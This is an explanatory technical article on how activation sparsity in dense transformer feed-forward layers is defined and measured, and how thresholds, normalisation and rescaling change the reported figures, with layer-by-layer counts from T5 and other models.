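# Activation sparsity in dense transformers: how it is measured and what it shows about efficiency and interpretability

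## What activations are and what it means for them to be sparse

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind almost all current language models. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of blocks, each with two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens, and the feed-forward layer (often called the MLP or FFN) processes each token separately.

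The feed-forward layer expands each token's vector into a longer one, and the numbers in that longer vector are activations. In a trained model, many activations are zero or close to it, and which ones are zero changes from token to token. Researchers call this activation sparsity and measure it as the share of activations that are zero, or negligible under a stated rule, for a given input. The activation ratio is the remaining share, so a sparsity of 90% means an activation ratio of 10%.

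### One token through the original layer

The earliest transformers had a feed-forward layer with two weight matrices and a simple function between them. Li, You and colleagues (2023), in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, who documented sparse activations throughout Google's T5 language model, write the layer as a sum over its neurons:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{ReLU}(\langle k_i, x\rangle)\, v_i$$

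The layer receives the token as a vector x, which has 768 entries in the base version of T5. The layer has 3,072 neurons, each with two lists of weights, k for reading and v for writing. To read, the layer multiplies x by k entry by entry and adds up the products. The result is a single number, which is large and positive when x points in much the same direction as k. The layer then applies ReLU (rectified linear unit), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, to get the neuron's activation. To write, the layer multiplies each neuron's v by its activation and adds up the results from all 3,072 neurons. This sum is the layer's output, which the model adds to the token's incoming vector. If K and V are the matrices containing all the k's and v's, the output is V ReLU(Kᵀx).

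A neuron is active on a token if its activation is above zero. If its activation is zero, removing the neuron would not change the layer's output for that token.

### The gated layer

Most newer models have three matrices where the original had two. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, replaced the reading step with two separate projections of x and multiplied their results together:

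$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = W_d\big((W_u x) \odot \sigma(W_g x)\big)$$

Here ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and σ is an activation function, usually SiLU or GELU. A neuron is now one row of W_g, the matching row of W_u and the matching column of W_d. One could look for zeros in any of four vectors, and the measured sparsity can differ between them. The names below follow *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues, 2025).

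| Vector | Formula | What one zero entry makes unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| Input | x | a column of W_u and a column of W_g |
| Up-projection | W_u x | a row of W_g and a column of W_d |
| Gate | σ(W_g x) | a row of W_u and a column of W_d |
| Intermediate | (W_u x) ⊙ σ(W_g x) | a column of W_d |

The intermediate vector corresponds most closely to the activations in the original layer, since each entry scales one neuron's output weights in the sum. It is also the hardest to exploit because, as *SGA-Sparse* (2026) points out, it is available only after the first two projections have been computed. Saving work in those projections requires predicting which entries will be small.

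Shazeer made the change to improve quality. A third matrix adds weights, so he cut the number of neurons from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the comparison fair. On a task of filling in missing text, the log-perplexity (a measure of prediction error) fell from 1.677 for the plain ReLU layer to 1.636 with a SiLU gate and 1.633 with a GELU gate. He had no explanation and credited the result to "divine benevolence". *Prox* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the SiLU version, SwiGLU, as the most widely adopted gated form and lists Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral among the models that use it.

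### Exact zeros and small values

The two newer activation functions, SiLU and GELU, are smoothed versions of ReLU. *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* (Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya, 2017) defines SiLU as the input x times its sigmoid, or x / (1 + e⁻ˣ). *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) defines GELU as x times the probability that a draw from a standard normal distribution falls below x.

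| Input | ReLU | SiLU | GELU |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0 | −0.033 | −0.0000014 |
| −3 | 0 | −0.142 | −0.004 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.269 | −0.159 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.841 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.858 | 2.996 |

ReLU sends every negative input to zero. SiLU sends negative inputs to small negative numbers, no lower than about -0.28, which approach zero as the input becomes very negative but never reach it. GELU behaves the same way, but its outputs approach zero much faster.

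Lomeli, Douze and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic activations*, trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter gated model once with ReLU and once with SiLU, and measured how many of the activation function's outputs were exactly zero. The share was 94.8% with ReLU and 0.0002% with SiLU. The ReLU model was slightly worse at predicting text (a validation loss of 2.161 against 2.122), which helps explain why developers gave up ReLU's sparsity.

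A SiLU model may not need all of its neurons for every token, despite the second count. Liu and colleagues plotted the intermediate values in one layer of Qwen3-8B and found a sharp peak around zero. A count of exact zeros misses the many values that are tiny but not zero. For SiLU and GELU models, researchers therefore need a rule for which values are small enough to ignore, such as a fixed cutoff, and the sparsity they report depends on that rule.

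A gated layer still produces zeros if its gate uses ReLU. Shazeer also tried this version, and it reached a log-perplexity of 1.645, close to the SiLU version.

### Dense models, and other things that can be sparse

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model instead splits some of its feed-forward layers into many smaller ones, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. *How Sparse Probability Maps Shape Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) compares a dense model with a mixture-of-experts model. Both have 1.01 billion parameters, but the mixture-of-experts model uses 302 million of them for each token.

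"Dense" describes how a model uses its weights, so a dense model can have very sparse activations. The standard computation still multiplies by the zeros. A model can also be sparse in both its weight use and its activations. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3.3 billion of its 31.7 billion parameters per token. Its experts use squared ReLU, which produces exact zeros like ReLU, so some neurons inside a chosen expert can also output zero.

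Weight sparsity, by contrast, means that entries of the weight matrices are zero, usually because the model has been pruned to remove weights that seemed unimportant. Pruned weights stay zero for every input, whereas activation sparsity changes with the token, so a neuron that is inactive on one token may matter a great deal on the next. Either kind of sparsity can occur without the other, since a matrix with half its entries removed can still produce a vector with no zeros, and applying ReLU to the output of a matrix with no zeros can give a vector that is mostly zeros.

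Attention sparsity occurs in the attention layer, the other half of the transformer block. Attention computes a weight for each pair of tokens, and sparse attention leaves out most pairs, which saves more computation as the text gets longer. Activation sparsity concerns the neurons active for a single token, regardless of the text's length.

### Sparse per token, sparse per neuron

"Sparse activations" can mean either that few neurons fire on any given token or that any given neuron fires on few tokens. The table below shows three possible versions of a layer with four neurons, each run on the same three-token text. Each cell lists the activations of neurons 1 to 4.

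| Token | Layer A | Layer B | Layer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 1.2, 0, 0, 0 | 1.2, 0, 0, 0 | 1.2, 0.7, 2.0, 0 |
| "river" | 0.7, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0.7, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| "froze" | 2.0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 2.0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Each layer has nine zeros among its twelve activations, a sparsity of 75%. Layers A and B are also equally sparse per token, with exactly one of the four neurons firing on each. In layer A, neuron 1 fires on every token and the other three neurons are dead. In layer B, neurons 1 to 3 each fire on just one token, a different one for each neuron. Layer C's neurons are as selective as layer B's, but three of the four fire on "the" and none fire on the other two tokens.

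Distinguishing these cases requires the distribution of activations, meaning how often each neuron fires and how many neurons fire on each token. The average share of zeros is not enough, because it is the same whether taken over tokens or over neurons. Both averages count the same zeros in the same table.

Neuroscientists met the same ambiguity in recordings from brains, and call the two properties population sparseness (one stimulus, many neurons) and lifetime sparseness (one neuron, many stimuli). A common measure, which *Bidirectional generative adversarial representation learning for natural stimulus synthesis* applies to both, is

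$$S = \frac{1 - \left(\sum r_i/n\right)^2 \big/ \sum \left(r_i^2/n\right)}{1 - 1/n}$$

where the r's are the n responses under study. It runs from 0, when all responses are equal, to 1, when only one differs from zero. In layer A every token scores 1, the maximum, and yet neuron 1 scores only 0.22 across the three tokens. In layer B the same neuron scores 1. This measure takes the size of the responses into account, so here even the averages need not agree, and *Contrast normalization contributes to a biologically-plausible model of receptive-field development* reports that for some coding schemes the two are surprisingly poorly correlated.

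Real models can partly resemble layer A. Lomeli and colleagues found that a large fraction of the rows in their ReLU model's gate matrix had a length under a thousandth of the average. The neurons for those rows are dead, and their zeros count towards the 94.8% sparsity. Li and colleagues looked for dead neurons in T5 and found none.

### Skipped work and specific neurons

Activation sparsity is of interest for two reasons, the first of which is efficiency. If an activation is zero, the model can skip fetching the corresponding column of weights from memory and multiplying by it. For a gated layer with N neurons and an input of D numbers, the three matrices take 3ND multiplications per token. Lomeli and colleagues calculate that if a fraction s of the gate vector is zero, (3 − 2s)ND are enough. The gate itself still needs its full ND, because the zeros aren't known until it has been computed.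 At 90% sparsity that leaves 1.2ND, or 40% of the original arithmetic, though less arithmetic doesn't always mean less time. With ReLU, skipping the zeros doesn't change the output. With SiLU or GELU, the skipped values are slightly different from zero, so the output changes, and the model has to be tested to see whether it still works.

The second is interpretability, the attempt to understand what goes on inside a model. The activation function acts on each neuron separately, which gives researchers a reason to study neurons one at a time, and a neuron that is inactive on nearly all inputs may represent something specific. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a neuron for "blue", which would be strongly active whenever the word is "blue" and close to zero otherwise. Changing its activation would push the model's output towards or away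 from blue things. A low firing rate shows that a neuron is usually inactive, but not what the inputs that activate it have in common.

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, in which case it is called polysemantic. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats and programming-language tokens. A leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features (properties of the input) than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions, provided that few of the features occur at once. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in small artificial networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. For large language models it is still a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues stress, and polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons to represent each feature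 separately.

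## How a threshold and a normalisation determine the measured sparsity

The rule for deciding which activations are small enough to ignore can greatly change the reported sparsity. In an example below, three such rules give 13%, 41% and 62% for the same vector. Rules differ in their cutoff and in their normalisation, which is the quantity each activation's size is compared with, such as the largest value in its vector.

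### Rules with a cutoff

In the table, the size of an activation is its absolute value.

| Rule | An activation counts as zero if | Effect of doubling the whole vector |
|---|---|---|
| Exact zeros | it equals 0 | none |
| Fixed threshold | its size is below a preset number, such as 0.1 | fewer zeros |
| Share of the maximum | its size is below, say, 10% of the largest in the vector | none |
| Standard deviation | its size is below a set multiple of the vector's standard deviation | none |
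| Calibration percentile | its size is below a cutoff under which a set share of activations fell on sample text | fewer zeros |
| Top-k | it is not among the k largest | none |
| Top-p | it is not among the largest activations that together make up a fraction p of the summed sizes | none |

In models that use ReLU or squared ReLU, sparsity can be measured by counting exact zeros, without choosing a threshold. *BitSparse* (2026) reports 92.7% sparsity for Nemotron-H-8B, a squared-ReLU model. However, this method counts neurons with tiny positive activations as active. When Luo, Song and colleagues (*Sparsing Law*, 2025) also skipped neurons with small outputs in a ReLU model with 0.8 billion parameters, the share of active neurons fell by a further 61%, while perplexity rose by 1%.

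With a fixed threshold, small values count as zeros too. FATReLU, which the survey *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) describes, moves ReLU's cutoff from zero to a positive number. Luo and colleagues point out that a one-sided cutoff like this doesn't suit SiLU, because it also discards the negative outputs. Applying the threshold to absolute values solves that problem, but it is still hard to find one threshold that suits every layer. Very small thresholds make sense only where most values are already exactly zero. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), researchers typically use a threshold of 0.00001 to count active features in a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that rewrites a model's activations as a sparse combination of learned features. In a SiLU layer with typical values around 1, almost every value would count as nonzero at that threshold.

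A cutoff based on the standard deviation adapts to the vector, but how many values it removes depends on their distribution. *Spark Transformer* (2025) uses such a cutoff to find roughly the k largest values without sorting. The values entering GELU in the trained Spark model were close to Gaussian (normal). A cutoff 1.28 standard deviations above the mean keeps about 10% of the values in a Gaussian distribution, but 8.2% in a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak at zero and longer tails.

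CATS (covered with the hardware timings) sets each cutoff at a percentile of the activation sizes in a sample text. This method reaches its target sparsity only on average. Suppose the activations follow a Laplace distribution and half of those in the sample text fall below the cutoff. A token with activations twice the usual size then has a sparsity of 29%, and one with activations half the usual size has a sparsity of 75%.

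With top-k, the researcher sets the sparsity, for example at 50%, and any finding is about how well the model still performs at that level. According to the survey, k is typically a fixed fraction of the layer's width, which makes every layer equally sparse. Top-p, the main rule used by Szatkowski and colleagues, lets the number of activations kept vary with the vector.

For a single vector, all rules based on size discard the smallest activations first, so two rules that discard the same number discard the same ones. Rules with equal average sparsity therefore differ only in how they spread the zeros over tokens and layers. This may be why Szatkowski and colleagues found that top-p and top-k gave very similar accuracy at equal average sparsity, although a cutoff relative to the maximum did worse in some settings.

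### Measures without a cutoff

A second family of measures has no cutoff and describes how unevenly the total is spread over the vector. For N activations with sizes c₁ to c_N, four of them are:

$$\text{Hoyer} = \frac{\sqrt{N} - \sum_i c_i \big/ \sqrt{\sum_i c_i^2}}{\sqrt{N}-1} \qquad\qquad \text{Gini} = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{c_{(k)}}{\sum_i c_i}\cdot\frac{N-k+\frac12}{N}$$

$$\text{kurtosis} = \frac{N\sum_i c_i^4}{\left(\sum_i c_i^2\right)^2} \qquad\qquad \text{peak ratio} = \frac{\max c - \text{mean } c}{\max c}$$

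The Gini index comes from economics, where it measures inequality of wealth. In its formula, c₍₁₎ is the smallest value and c₍N₎ is the largest. The Hoyer measure uses the same ratio of the mean to the root mean square as the neuroscientists' measure in the previous section, but doesn't square it. It also runs from 0 to 1.

In *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, Hurley and Rickard (2008) tested fifteen sparsity measures against six properties, most taken from the study of wealth. The table shows which of five measures satisfy each property.

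| Property | Change to the vector | Sparsity should | Measures that satisfy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Hood | move an amount from a larger entry to a smaller one, keeping their order | fall | Hoyer, Gini |
| Scaling | multiply every entry by the same positive number | stay the same | exact zeros, kurtosis, Hoyer, Gini |
| Rising Tide | add the same positive amount to every entry | fall | kurtosis, Hoyer, Gini |
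| Cloning | append a copy of the vector to itself | stay the same | Gini |
| Bill Gates | make one entry larger and larger | rise | kurtosis, Hoyer, Gini |
| Babies | append a zero | rise | exact zeros, fixed threshold, Hoyer, Gini |

Moving 1 from the largest entry of the vector (0, 1, 3, 5) to the second entry gives (0, 2, 3, 4). This lowers the Gini index from 0.47 to 0.36 and the Hoyer measure from 0.48 to 0.33, but the share of exact zeros stays at 25%.

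Some of the failures are less serious than they look. Hurley and Rickard count zeros, whereas activation sparsity is the share of zeros, which stays the same when a vector is joined to a copy of itself. They also define kurtosis without the factor N, which would make it satisfy Cloning and Babies. Hoyer's failure on Cloning hardly matters in wide layers. For Laplace-distributed activations, Hoyer is 0.304 at a width of 768 and 0.295 at 27,648. The fixed threshold's failure on Scaling is more serious and causes most of the problems described below.

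The peak ratio was not among the fifteen. It satisfies every property except Robin Hood, because moving an amount between two entries below the maximum does not change it. It is the same, apart from a factor of k/(k − 1), where k is the number of stimuli, as the selectivity index that *A model of human motor sequence learning explains facilitation and interference effects* adopts from visual cortex research. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, applies it to the activations of 239,616 Gemma-2-2B neurons across the tokens of a prompt and finds an average of 0.67. But the main prompt had only eight words. Eight independent draws from a Laplace distribution score about 0.6 on average, so 0.67 is weak evidence that these neurons are selective.

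In *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026) use another measure, the share of the sum of squares that comes from the largest 10% of entries. They found that a model's last hidden state, the vector from which it predicts the next token, becomes "sparser" by this measure and by Hoyer's as questions get harder. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the correlation with difficulty was above 0.89 in absolute value. "Sparser" here means more concentrated, which could be because many entries shrank or because a few grew, and no entry has to be near zero.

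Concentration also doesn't determine how much work a model can skip. A vector with half its entries at zero and the other half equal has a Gini index of 0.50. A large sample from a Laplace distribution has the same Gini index and the same Hoyer sparsity, but it contains no zeros.

### The same activations under different rules

The table gives the result of each rule for a hypothetical vector of 10,000 activations centred on zero. The activations follow a Laplace or a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation (SD) of 1 or 0.1. In the last column, one of the Laplace values is 1,000. The TEAL paper, covered with the hardware timings, reports distributions with shapes close to these two in real models.

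| Measure | Laplace, SD 1 | Laplace, SD 0.1 | Gaussian, SD 1 | Gaussian, SD 0.1 | Laplace, SD 1, with one value of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact zeros | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Size below 0.1 | 13% | 76% | 8% | 68% | 13% |
| Size below 0.1 SD | 13% | 13% | 8% | 8% | 76% |
| Size below 10% of the maximum | 62% | 62% | 31% | 31% | 99.99% |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 41% | 41% | 35% | 35% | 44% |
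| Gini | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Hoyer | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.93 |
| Kurtosis | 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 | about 9,800 |
| Peak ratio | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.999 |

For a fixed threshold t and a standard deviation s, the share of Laplace values that count as zero is

$$P(|a| < t) = 1 - e^{-\sqrt{2}\,t/s}$$

With t = 0.1, the measured sparsity is 13% for s = 1 and 76% for s = 0.1. Dividing the vector by ten makes the layer look almost six times as sparse, although it doesn't change any neuron's importance relative to the others.

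Top-p removes this dependence on scale. Let u be the cutoff divided by the mean activation magnitude. If activations follow a Laplace distribution, those with magnitudes above the cutoff contribute a fraction (1 + u)e⁻ᵘ of the total magnitude. For p = 0.9, this gives u = 0.53, so 1 − e⁻ᵘ = 41% of activations fall below the cutoff. For a Gaussian distribution, the fraction is exp(−u²/2), where u is now the cutoff in standard deviations. This gives u = 0.46, and 35% of activations fall below the cutoff.

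Random Gaussian numbers have a top-p sparsity of 35% and a Gini index of 0.41, so a similar figure for a trained layer is not evidence that training made it sparse. This baseline depends on the rule. Szatkowski and colleagues also tried top-p with squares in place of absolute values, which at p = 0.9 raises the baseline from 35% to 56% for Gaussian values and from 41% to 67% for Laplace values.

A cutoff relative to the maximum doesn't depend on scale either, but it depends on the vector's width, because larger samples tend to have larger maximums. Typically, 53% of values fall below a tenth of the maximum in a sample of 1,000 Laplace values, and 62% in a sample of 10,000. For Gaussian values, the share rises from 27% to 31%. A wider model could therefore look sparser under this rule even if its activations had the same distribution.

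### Massive activations

The value of 1,000 in the last column is an example of a massive activation, a rare activation far larger than the rest of its vector. A tenth of the maximum is now 100, so the other 9,999 values count as zero. The outlier also makes the standard deviation ten times as large, which raises the sparsity under that rule from 13% to 76%. Top-p changes little, because the other values still make up most of the sum. If the outlier were 100,000, it alone would make up more than 90% of the sum, and top-p would also give 99.99%. Kurtosis and Hoyer use powers of the activations, so even an outlier of 1,000 changes them a lot, but the Gini index rises only from 0.50 to 0.56.

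Large language models produce such values, mostly in the vectors that pass from block to block. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, traced them to a single entry in the input of one feed-forward layer. If that entry is extreme enough, a few columns of the layer's down-projection matrix W_d dominate its output, and these columns have very large values in the same few positions. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) describes a similar process in Qwen3-4B, where unusually large weights in one layer and in the normalisation before it amplify a particular token, typically the first in the text, and later layers pass the large values on.

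Szatkowski and colleagues found unexpectedly high top-p sparsity in a few layers, particularly in the gate vectors of Gemma3-27B, and attributed it to massive activations. Some layers had zeros even at p = 1, where the rule should keep everything. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding a tiny value to a very large total can leave the total unchanged, and the tiny value appears to contribute nothing.

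Massive activations can affect the sparsity measured even with a fixed threshold, because a normalisation layer rescales the feed-forward layer's input. Most current models use RMSNorm, which divides a token's vector by its root mean square and then multiplies each entry by a learned gain. Take a vector with 2,500 entries, one of them 5,000 and the rest of size 1. Its root mean square is about 100, so with gains of 1 the ordinary entries shrink from 1 to 0.01. At a threshold of 0.1, every entry of the input vector except one now counts as zero. Few tokens have massive activations, so the effect on average sparsity over long texts is much smaller than the effect on those tokens.

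### Rescaling a neuron without changing the model

Apart from outliers, the scale of a neuron's intermediate activation is partly arbitrary. In a gated layer, neuron i has weights g for the gate, u for the up-projection and d for the output. Its activation h and the layer's output are

$$h_i = (u_i \cdot x)\,\sigma(g_i \cdot x), \qquad \mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_i h_i\, d_i$$

Now multiply u by a number c and divide d by c. The neuron's contribution to the output becomes

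$$(c\,u_i \cdot x)\,\sigma(g_i \cdot x)\,\frac{d_i}{c} = h_i\, d_i$$

The activation is c times as large, but the contribution is unchanged for every input, so the model computes the same function. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) writes out this symmetry for SiLU gates. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) gives it for gated layers in general, with a separate nonzero factor for each neuron.

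The next table applies it to a layer with four neurons whose output weights all have length 1. For neuron 1, c is 1/100.

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation before | 9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| Activation after | 0.09 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| Length of output weights after | 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Length of contribution, before and after | 9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 |

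The layer produces the same output as before, but its measured sparsity rises from 25% to 50% with a fixed threshold of 0.1 and falls from 75% to 25% with top-p at 0.9. Under the fixed threshold, the neuron that contributes most to the output now counts as inactive. Under top-p, the sparsity falls because neuron 1 no longer makes up 90% of the sum.

Using a scale-invariant measure does not prevent this. Top-p, Gini and Hoyer stay the same if every neuron is rescaled by the same c, as Jin and colleagues note for their own measure, but here c can differ between neurons. For a single token with no activations that are exactly zero, we can choose each neuron's c so that every activation has magnitude 1, which lowers the Gini index to 0.

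The length of each neuron's contribution, |h| times the length of d, does stay the same. It is sometimes called the neuron's output norm. In the example, a cutoff of 0.1 on this norm gives 25% both times. CETT, explained in the section on zeroing small activations, ranks neurons by it. One can also rescale each neuron so that its output weights have length 1, then apply any of the rules to the intermediate vector.

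This rescaling changes neither the number of exact zeros nor counts based on the gate vector, which doesn't depend on u or d. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) explains that the gate weights g can't be rescaled in the same way, because doubling the input of SiLU doesn't double its output (SiLU(1) is 0.73 and SiLU(2) is 1.76). However, the gate vector only partly determines a neuron's contribution, because the gate activation is multiplied by the up-projection. A neuron with a gate activation of 0.05 and an up-projection of 20 has an intermediate activation of 1.

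In the original two-matrix ReLU layer, multiplying a neuron's reading weights and any bias by a positive constant c, and dividing its writing weights by c, leaves the layer's output unchanged. This rescaling also leaves the count of exact zeros unchanged, but it can change how many activations fall below a fixed threshold like the one in FATReLU.

A trained model's scale depends on how training starts and proceeds. A penalty on squared weights, for instance, favours the c at which u and d have equal length. The starting scale can also make a large difference to the trained model's perplexity. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) rescaled these weights in a small 48-layer gated model before training it. With an ordinary optimiser, the final perplexity was 34.78 points higher than with a method that corrects for the rescaling. The corrected version came close to the original model's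 28.48. These results come from one run of each version. Two models from different training recipes could therefore have different fixed-threshold counts partly because their scales differ.

### Gains in the normalisation layer

The input vector has a similar symmetry. If z is the token's vector before RMSNorm and γ the list of gains, entry j of the feed-forward layer's input is

$$x_j = \gamma_j\, \frac{z_j}{\mathrm{rms}(z)}$$

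Both projections multiply this entry by a column of weights. The up-projection of neuron i, for example, is

$$(W_u x)_i = \sum_j (W_u)_{ij}\,\gamma_j\, \frac{z_j}{\mathrm{rms}(z)}$$

Multiplying the gain γ_j by c and dividing column j of both W_u and W_g by c makes entry j of the input vector c times as large. The gate, up-projection, intermediate and output vectors do not change.

An input entry of 0.5 is active at a threshold of 0.1. If the gain is a tenth as large and the weights are ten times as large, the same entry is 0.05 and counts as zero. Top-p on the input vector also changes if the gains change by different factors. Some interpretability software multiplies the gains into the following matrices and sets them to 1 when it loads a model. Two people could then measure the input sparsity of the same published model at the same threshold and get different answers. As with neurons,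 multiplying the size of each entry by the length of the weight columns it meets in W_u and W_g corrects for this.

An absolute cutoff on output norms has a similar weakness in models such as Gemma 2, which also normalise the feed-forward layer's output. In these models, scaling all of W_d by a positive number multiplies every neuron's output norm by that number but leaves the model's function essentially unchanged. A cutoff relative to the length of the layer's whole output avoids this problem.

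### One vector, one layer or the whole model

A rule that compares activations with a maximum, a sum or a percentile must also specify which activations are used to compute that value. For example, suppose two equally wide layers have Laplace-distributed activations, ten times as large in the first layer as in the second. Applying top-p at 0.9 to each vector separately gives both layers a sparsity of 41%. Applying it once to the two vectors combined gives 25% for the first layer and 94% for the second, with an average of 59%. The first layer's lower sparsity in the combined case reflects only the larger scale of its activations. As the rescaling symmetry shows, this larger scale need not mean that its neurons contribute more.

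The count also depends on how many tokens it covers. In the previous section's example, layers A and B both had one active neuron out of four on every token. Layer A used the same neuron for all three tokens, while layer B used a different one each time, so over the full text 25% of the neurons in A and 75% of those in B are active at least once. *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers* (2024) counts active neurons per token, per sequence and per batch of sequences, and finds that the ranking of layers by active neurons changes from one level to the next.

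Measures without a cutoff need the same information. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) calculates Hoyer sparsity both for each input across neurons (population sparseness) and for each neuron across inputs (lifetime sparseness).

Averaging sparsity over training also gives a different figure from measuring the finished model. In *BitSparse*, the sparsity of a squared-ReLU model with 162 million parameters starts at about 50%, as expected if random weights make half the inputs to the activation function negative, and quickly rises to 82%. An average over all training steps includes the less sparse beginning, so *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima* (2026) reports it separately from the sparsity on test data.

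The largest differences arise when a figure for one vector is used for the whole model. In Llama 3.1 8B, the feed-forward layers hold about 81% of the weights in the transformer blocks, and attention holds the rest. If half of the intermediate activations are zero, the model can skip half of W_d, one of three equally large feed-forward matrices. That is 13% of the weights in the blocks. If a predictor could identify the same neurons in advance, the model could also skip their rows in the other two matrices, which would raise the figure to 40%. "50% sparsity" can therefore correspond to a model-wide sparsity of 13% or 40%.

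The 92.7% for Nemotron-H-8B likewise covers only the feed-forward blocks, with equal weight for each. It excludes the model's attention and Mamba blocks (Mamba is an alternative to attention). *BitSparse* also gives the range across 256 batches, and the average in the least sparse batch was 91.8%.

### What a paper needs to report

For others to compare its sparsity figure with their own, a paper needs to give:

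- **The vector.** In the pretrained Gemma3-27B, the sparsity that Szatkowski and colleagues could induce while keeping 99% of the model's performance was 42% for the up-projection and 74% for the intermediate vector.
- **The rule and its cutoff.** *Do we need sparsity afterall?* reports that neurons in Gemma-2-2B are above a threshold on an average of 9.5% of tokens, but doesn't give the threshold, so nobody can compare the 9.5% with another model's figure.
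- **The scale.** For a fixed threshold, this means at least the standard deviation of the activations in each layer, as well as any rescaling of the weights or gains before the measurement. Output norms would allow a comparison between differently scaled versions of the same model.
- **The pool.** A maximum, a sum or a percentile can come from one token's vector, a layer or the whole model, and a percentile also depends on the sample text.
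- **The text and the tokens.** This includes whether the first token and other tokens with massive activations are in the sample.
- **The denominator and the averaging.** The figure can be a share of the activations in one vector or of all the weights in the blocks. Dead neurons belong in a separate count.

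## Counts of active neurons, layer by layer

The most direct way to study activation sparsity is to run a trained model on ordinary text and count the neurons that fire. Most layer-by-layer counts come from models with ReLU or squared ReLU, where researchers can count exact zeros.

### T5 and the Vision Transformer

Researchers had already noticed sparse activations in transformers, but Li and colleagues counted them more widely in their 2022 T5 paper. They trained T5-Base to fill in missing stretches of web text and tracked the share of nonzero activations in every layer. The model has 12 encoder layers, which read the input, and 12 decoder layers, which write the output. The share began at about 50%, as expected with random weights. By the end of training, it averaged 2.7% across the 24 layers, ranging from 1.1% to 12.0%. Each layer has 3,072 neurons, so an average of 83 were active per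 token, with 34 in the sparsest layer and 369 in the densest.

Text from outside the training data gave almost the same figures. The team also counted zeros in ViT (Vision Transformer), an image classifier. ViT normally uses GELU, so they trained a version with ReLU. Its accuracy was slightly lower (47.58% instead of 47.78%), and on average 6.3% of its activations were nonzero. Sparsity appeared even when the image labels were random (see the section on where sparsity comes from). In both T5 and ViT, the first few and last few layers were denser than those in between.

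Larger models had a lower percentage of active neurons. In a T5 model with 32 layers, many of the middle layers had less than 1% nonzero activations, while no layer of the shallower models went that low. Making the layers wider also lowered the percentage but raised the number of active neurons, so a wider model can skip a larger share of its neurons and still need more computation for each token.

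To check whether the 2.7% average came from a few neurons that always fire and many that never do, Li and colleagues recorded how often each neuron in the first encoder layer of a trained T5-Base fired over 409,600 tokens. A few fired on about half of the tokens, but 93.5% fired on fewer than 10%. The least active fired on about 0.001% of tokens, or roughly four times in the sample, so none was dead. The other layers looked similar.

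### A six-layer model counted at three levels

In *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, Cody Wild and Jesper Anderson of Google Research looked at which neurons a layer reuses. They trained a six-layer model with 32,768 neurons per layer to predict the next token of web text. Then they counted how many neurons fired on a single token, how many fired at least once in a 512-token sequence, and how many fired at least once in a batch of 16 sequences (8,192 tokens).

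| Layer | Active per token | Used in a sequence | Used in a batch | Average firing rate of the neurons used in a batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1% | 12.2% | 13.3% | 31% |
| 2 | 6.8% | 71.7% | 79.3% | 9% |
| 3 | 7.1% | 58.8% | 71.0% | 10% |
| 4 | 6.4% | 54.2% | 73.0% | 9% |
| 5 | 2.6% | 50.7% | 86.1% | 3% |
| 6 | 3.0% | 58.0% | 95.6% | 3% |

The last column follows from two of the others, because

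$$\text{share active per token} = \text{share used in the batch} \times \text{average firing rate of those neurons}$$

The first and last layers activate similar shares of their neurons per token, 4.1% and 3.0%, but the first layer draws on a much smaller pool of neurons across tokens. It activates about 1,340 neurons per token from a pool of about 4,360, while the last layer activates about 980 from a pool of more than 31,000. The first layer resembles layer A in the earlier four-neuron example, which used the same neuron for every token, and the last resembles layer B, which used a different one each time.

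Wild and Anderson report a correlation of −0.15 between the share of neurons active per token and the share active per batch, and they call it moderate. A value that small, from only six layers, is no evidence of a relationship. Without the first layer, the figures in the table give a much stronger correlation of −0.87, meaning that layers that use fewer neurons per token tend to use more over a batch.

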